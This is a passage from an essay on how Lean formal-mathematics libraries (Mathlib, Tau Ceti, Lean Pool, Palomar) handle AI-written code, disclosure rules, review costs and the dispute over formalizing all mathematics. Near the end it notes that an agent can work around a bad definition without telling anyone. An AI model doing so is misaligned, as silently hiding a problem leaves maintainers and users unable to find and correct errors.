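|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | People, who must disclose and understand any AI-written code | Human experts | General definitions, maintained indefinitely | Authors revise it before it enters, and maintainers repair it later |
| Tau Ceti | AI contributors following human plans | AI models | Code that aims to be correct and reusable | Reviewers block it, or AI workers repair it |
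| Lean Pool | People and agents with a finished project | Automated checks and an AI model | Proofs that compile with a recent Mathlib | Agents repair projects that break |
| Palomar | People responsible for a formalization, or with their approval | Automated checks and an AI model | A fixed version whose proof matches its formal statement | The old version stays, and authors can submit a new one |
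| merely-true | Approved accounts | Nobody | Code that compiles | Any contributor can rewrite or delete it |

All of these are operating except merely-true, whose rules Kim Morrison and Johan Commelin drew up in late 2025. In *sloplib*, a forum discussion that Buzzard (2026) started in February, Morrison wrote that they had never launched it.

Mathlib's maintainers make the strongest commitment to the work they accept. According to the Lean Community's *Mathlib's values*, they take responsibility for every accepted line indefinitely, so they ask for much more than a valid proof. For example, Mathlib's calculus is general enough to work over the p-adic numbers, an alternative to the real numbers that number theorists use. A shared library may need this generality even though a calculus textbook wouldn't.

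In Tau Ceti, people own the roadmaps, which set out what to formalize, and agents own the code. People can report a problem in the code but leave the repair to agents. Tau Ceti has a rule against pushing its material upstream into Mathlib, though Mathlib contributors may adopt and rework it. The rule keeps Tau Ceti's output out of Mathlib's review queue, but even an excellent definition reaches Mathlib only if a person decides to bring it over.

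Contributors to Tau Ceti pay for the AI that writes their code. The project currently pays for reviews but wants its largest contributors to cover them later, possibly by running their own models as reviewers. The same company's models could then write and review a pull request, which would make the reviewer more likely to miss the writer's mistakes, unless Tau Ceti assigns reviews across companies.

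Lean Pool accepts only finished formalizations of known, named results. The archive had 211 projects and 3.2 million lines in September (Ilin, 2026, *Lean Pool*), and its *lean-pool* page has since listed 406 projects and 14.9 million lines. Most projects are independent of each other, so two can define the same notion differently without breaking any rule.

Palomar is closer to a preprint server. An author submits a short "challenge file" containing the formal statement, along with a separate proof of any length and a description in ordinary language (Tao 2026, *Palomar*). Comparator checks that the proof establishes the statement, and an AI model checks that the statement appears to match the description. Tao stresses that these checks fall well short of human peer review.

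The challenge file can have at most 1,000 lines and can import only Lean itself, Mathlib, Tau Ceti and CSLib. Palomar prominently flags statements that use Tau Ceti or CSLib, because readers then have more code to trust. These rules let readers find the definitions a statement uses. If a project used `BoundedFun` in its main statement, the wrong definition would be in the challenge file or in one of those four libraries. The registered theorem would still be correct if the project used `BoundedFun` only inside a proof.

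A fixed version also protects a result from drift, since nobody can edit its definitions. But Palomar doesn't update old entries, so a result may no longer compile with the Mathlib version a new project uses.

### Merging anything that compiles

The rules of merely-true, which thequantummilkman quotes in full, allow submissions only from accounts with an identifiable link to a person, laboratory or company. A pull request is merged once it passes the automatic checks. Contributors may rewrite or delete one another's work, but vandalism and edit wars lead to increasingly long suspensions. With each new version of Lean, the maintainers would delete every file that no longer compiled and announce the deletions, so that agents could repair and restore the files.

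Lean Pool's records suggest how much would disappear. Ilin gives the number of projects that failed to compile at each of six updates:

| New Lean version | Projects tested | Projects that failed |
|---|---|---|
| 4.31.0-rc1 | 59 | 44 (75%) |
| 4.32.0-rc1 | 91 | 58 (64%) |
| 4.33.0-rc1 | 143 | 100 (70%) |
| 4.33.0-rc2 | 145 | 19 (13%) |
| 4.34.0-rc1 | 148 | 3 (2%) |
| 4.34.0 | 191 | 97 (51%) |

Under the deletion rule, each failed project would have lost at least one file and any file that imported it. The blogger therefore suggests keeping the broken theorems and replacing their proofs with `sorry`. Lean Pool instead has agents repair the projects before it adopts the new version.

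All three flaws in the agent's pull request would enter merely-true at once. The restricted `IsPrime` would do the most damage because it would change the meaning of theorems that other contributors wrote. Identifiable accounts discourage deliberate vandalism but don't help with honest mistakes that nobody notices.

Automatic merging is much safer when agents supply only proofs. In unsorry, a library with automatic merging, an agent usually proves a Lean statement marked `sorry` and submits the proof. The quality of such a library depends on whoever writes the statements.

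### Disclosure and accountability

Mathlib accepts AI-assisted work if the contributor discloses the use of AI and can explain and justify the code. In one case on the Lean community's forum, a contributor offered files that consisted mostly of definitions. One of them, `FejerKernelIdentity`, was named after an identity in Fourier analysis, but it stated only that `True` holds for every positive y and every x. A reviewer replied that the contributor seemed to be pasting AI output without understanding what it means to formalize a theorem.

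Large software projects have adopted similar rules. LLVM, a collection of tools for building compilers, lets contributors use any AI tool, but they must read and review the output before asking anyone else to. They remain fully accountable for it and should be able to answer questions about it. They must label contributions with substantial AI-generated content. The policy bans agents that act without human approval, apart from one bot that maintains build files. Only people may work on issues marked as suitable for beginners.

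As a general principle, LLVM expects the project to gain more from a contribution than its reviewers spend on it. If a pull request doesn't meet that standard, maintainers can label it "extractive" and ask the author to make it smaller, simpler or more useful. If the author doesn't, maintainers can have the discussion locked.

Five teams in the Rust programming language project adopted their own LLM policy in August 2026. Nelson (2026) explains in *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy* that polished work no longer shows that its contributor made an effort or understands it. Reviewers used to rely on that signal to decide how closely to read. The rustc-dev-guide's *Writing LLM-created code* therefore requires people to write their own pull request descriptions, comments and disclosures.

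Projects differ on whether authors must disclose AI use. The *AI/LLM tool policy* of PROJ, a library that converts map coordinates, requires labels. The *Policy for LLM (AI) Use* of web-platform-tests, a shared set of tests for web browsers, only encourages authors to describe how they used AI.

In *Disclosure of AI tools in PRs*, Tao (2026) raised the question of disclosing AI use in a project on the prime number theorem. He expected people to forget voluntary statements. Others suggested listing the AI as a co-author of each change, which some tools do automatically. Alex Kontorovich asked whether code counts as AI-generated if he consults Claude about theorem names and syntax and copies parts of the answers.

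People may also hide their use of AI if disclosure puts them at a disadvantage, as Niels Voss pointed out in a September 2025 discussion about Mathlib. Developers on the Haskell mailing list have argued about whether disclosure invites distrust. One replied that programmers have always been expected to acknowledge copied code, and that knowing its origin helps the reviewer. Both concerns are reasonable, and a project can reduce the conflict by using disclosure labels to decide what to check rather than whether to accept the work.

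The case for these rules rests on maintainers' experience, not on measurements of code quality or reviewing time. Their effect would be hard to measure. People label AI-written pull requests because a rule makes them, so a project can't just compare labeled pull requests from before and after it adopted the rule. A better test would compare total reviewing time and later repairs in projects that adopt a rule with those in similar projects that don't.

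Accountability rules probably limit volume. At 200 lines an hour, the rate used earlier for careful reading, a contributor would need 15 hours to read a 3,000-line pull request before submitting it. This limit protects reviewers, but it would rule out a library like Tau Ceti, where agents write far more than their operators can read.

### The dispute over formalizing everything

In autumn 2026, a dispute arose over whether to formalize all known mathematics as quickly as possible. Justin Asher, who co-created Lean Pool with Ilin, argued in *Formalize everything, now!* (Asher, 2026) that AI can now translate mathematics into Lean at scale, and that people should use it to build one public library. He supports the mathematician Jared Duker Lichtman's proposal for a coordinated project, which Lichtman compares to the Human Genome Project.

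Asher's main premise is that machines will soon produce more mathematics than people can read, and that they can build only on mathematics that is already formalized. One example is OpenAI's disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a problem about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. The argument is short, but it depends on class field theory, a part of number theory that Mathlib lacked. A Lean version that assumed two results from that theory took about 33,000 lines, while the complete version took 1.2 million.

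Separate teams now repeatedly formalize the same background in incompatible forms. Asher wants to do this work once, in a library that has a single definition of each concept and links each statement to its informal source. He acknowledges that existing AI-written code doesn't meet this standard. For example, Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem establishes many background results only in the special cases it needs.

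Lichtman estimates that formalizing all known mathematics would take about 10 billion lines. Building the Fermat proof takes about five and a half hours on a 96-core machine, so if build time grew in proportion to length, building the whole library on it would take nearly six months. Asher therefore also calls for distributed builds and shared caches. Human review would be a bigger obstacle. Thirty reviewers, together reading the 36,000 lines a week estimated earlier, would need more than 5,000 years to read 10 billion lines.

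On October 16, Avigad and colleagues replied to the recent calls for speed. They support the goal but argue that a formalization has little value if nobody uses it. Most of the theorems in question were never seriously in doubt, so a Lean proof is valuable mainly because people can use it to generalize results, connect different areas and improve concepts. They accept that correctness matters more for new results, such as OpenAI's on the Navier–Stokes equations.

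Their most controversial claim is that a poor formalization of existing results is worse than none. They worry that a failed project would waste millions of dollars, discourage good research and make it hard for anyone to try again. According to Alonso (2026), in *Formalize all of mathematics, but do it right*, they list ten values for formal libraries:

1. Build on libraries that people manage, especially Mathlib.
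2. Cover subjects thoroughly and broadly.
3. Avoid duplicates and state theorems in general form.
4. Review additions in public.
5. Publish code that is free, open-source and works with other libraries.
6. Keep up with every version of Lean and Mathlib.
7. Be willing to change.
8. Document and organize the material.
9. Link it to the existing literature.
10. Set standards and keep to them, because leaving bad code to fix later is counterproductive.

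Asher's plan already includes several of these, such as avoiding duplicates, publishing openly and linking to the literature. Avigad and colleagues think most of mathematics could be formalized within three years, and they aren't asking for a slow, human-only effort. Alonso reports that they call for resources for Tau Ceti and for Formal Frontier, a project in which AI agents turn texts into formal libraries. They also want a nonprofit platform that leaves mathematicians in control of the tools.

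The disagreement is therefore about how good code must be before it enters the shared library. The claim that poor code is worse than none is also hard to reconcile with merely-true, since Morrison and Commelin are among the reply's authors. The explanation may be that merely-true would have kept low-quality code separate, with almost no promises to users.

### Cleaning up later

There is good evidence that bad definitions are hard to fix later. The sphere-packing team threw away AI-written code because repairing it took more effort than starting again, and about two weeks of revision barely improved the definitions that Ilin and Nugent's agent had written.

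The evidence on proofs is more encouraging. One set of changes to Lean Pool removed almost 55,000 lines and made the archive build about 6% faster. Another removed 12,500 lines but made the build 5% slower, so shorter code doesn't always build faster. Ilin wrote only one page of the paper and AI produced nearly all the rest, but the figures come from the archive's own records and test builds.

Definitions are harder to replace than proofs because other code depends on them. Replacing `EvenNat` with Mathlib's `Even` takes minutes if three theorems use `EvenNat`, but much longer if 3,000 do, and many of those theorems may be in other people's projects.

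The effects of low standards could also compound. In the discussion that Buzzard started, Joseph Myers suggested that if AI-written code is ten times too long at each level of a theory, a result that rests on three levels could need a thousand times as much code. This is a guess, but the problem does build up, because a definition that is too narrow forces later authors to write several versions of the next one. Shreyas Srinivas added that future models may learn from the poor code, and that there could soon be more of it than there is code in Mathlib.

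Mathlib's redesign of its type classes shows that even high standards don't remove the need for later repairs. A sensible compromise would be to apply strict standards to definitions and theorem statements from the start and to accept clumsy proofs. Axiom's Stacks library will test the alternative, because the company has released agent-written code before full human review and hopes that contributors will improve it. How quickly that code reaches the reviewed part of the library, and how many definitions change on the way, would be good evidence of how much work the cleanup takes.

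### Whether a first version discourages a better one

Chris Birkbeck, who helped formalize the sphere-packing proof, worried in the same February discussion that a low-quality library would harm Mathlib. Once a result exists in Lean, people may not bother to write a better version. Those who do may get little credit, because an AI "already did" the work.

The best-known cases are evidence against this. Buzzard is continuing to formalize a more modern proof of Fermat's Last Theorem after Anthropic's success, and the sphere-packing team rewrote its own project. But both efforts were already under way, and Buzzard has a five-year grant of about £934,000, so they provide little evidence about how a student would choose a thesis topic. Nobody can count the projects that people decided not to start.

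To reduce the risk to students, Tau Ceti asks people to register the projects they plan to work on. If a student doesn't want a competing formalization, Tau Ceti offers to delete the overlapping material from its plans or even from the library. It won't do this for someone who claims an area as broad as "differential geometry", and it doesn't wait for other people who want to formalize foundational material. According to its documentation, code that is merely correct and reusable shouldn't stop anyone from writing a better-organized version.

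Whether people accept that argument depends partly on how universities reward such work. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) gives the recommendations of 32 mathematicians who met in October. They want the profession to value being first less, especially when AI can produce an argument with little effort. They also want hiring and promotion committees to credit formalization, clear exposition and maintaining shared projects. If universities adopted these proposals, improving an existing Lean version could help someone's career. Until then, Birkbeck's concern is reasonable, particularly for people without permanent jobs.

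### Whether agents can rebuild cheaply

If agents can rebuild a library with little effort, a bad first version does less harm. Agents can already write code quickly, as the 11-day Fermat proof shows, and keep it compiling, as Lean Pool's updates show. However, Lean Pool's last update needed more work after the first round of repairs.

Rebuilding requires someone to decide on better definitions, check them and move every dependent project to the new version, as well as write the new code. The price of checking can rise as reviews become more thorough. Lean Pool's earlier AI reviews had a median cost of 20 cents, while six reviews by a newer service had a median equivalent price of $89. The archive later redesigned and paused its review service. Even $89 is cheap compared with an expert's time, but Ilin didn't measure how many errors either service caught.

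Easy rebuilding would also weaken Asher's case for urgency, because little is lost by waiting if agents will soon be able to formalize a whole subject well in a few days. Asher would answer that researchers are already formalizing the same background several times over. That duplication is a good reason to share foundations now, but it supports prioritizing the most widely used parts of mathematics over formalizing everything at once.

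### How people come to trust a result

In 1979 the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that mathematicians trust a theorem only after other people have read the proof, explained it to one another, simplified it and used the result elsewhere. This process tends to reveal errors. De Millo and colleagues doubted that formal proofs of computer programs could earn trust this way, because such proofs are so long and tedious that nobody would want to read them.

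Proof checkers remove much of this objection, because nobody has to read a proof that a kernel has checked. But the objection still applies to definitions and statements, and Tau Ceti likewise relies on later use to build trust in its own.

A library's rules affect how much of this use there is. An integrated library makes later authors build on earlier definitions, so a mistake is more likely to be noticed, but it also does more damage until then. In an archive of independent projects, a wrong definition does less damage but may go unnoticed for years. There is some reuse in Lean Pool. For example, a project on additive combinatorics uses the archive's existing material on entropy.

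Agents can also expose errors by using a library, as when FormaTheoria's agents couldn't apply a mistranslated theorem. But an agent can work around a bad definition without telling anyone, whereas a mathematician who gets stuck is likely to ask a colleague. The Harvard summit recommended that subject experts guide the building and maintenance of formal libraries. It also held that authors must take responsibility for their claims, and that neither formal proof nor AI review can do this for them.
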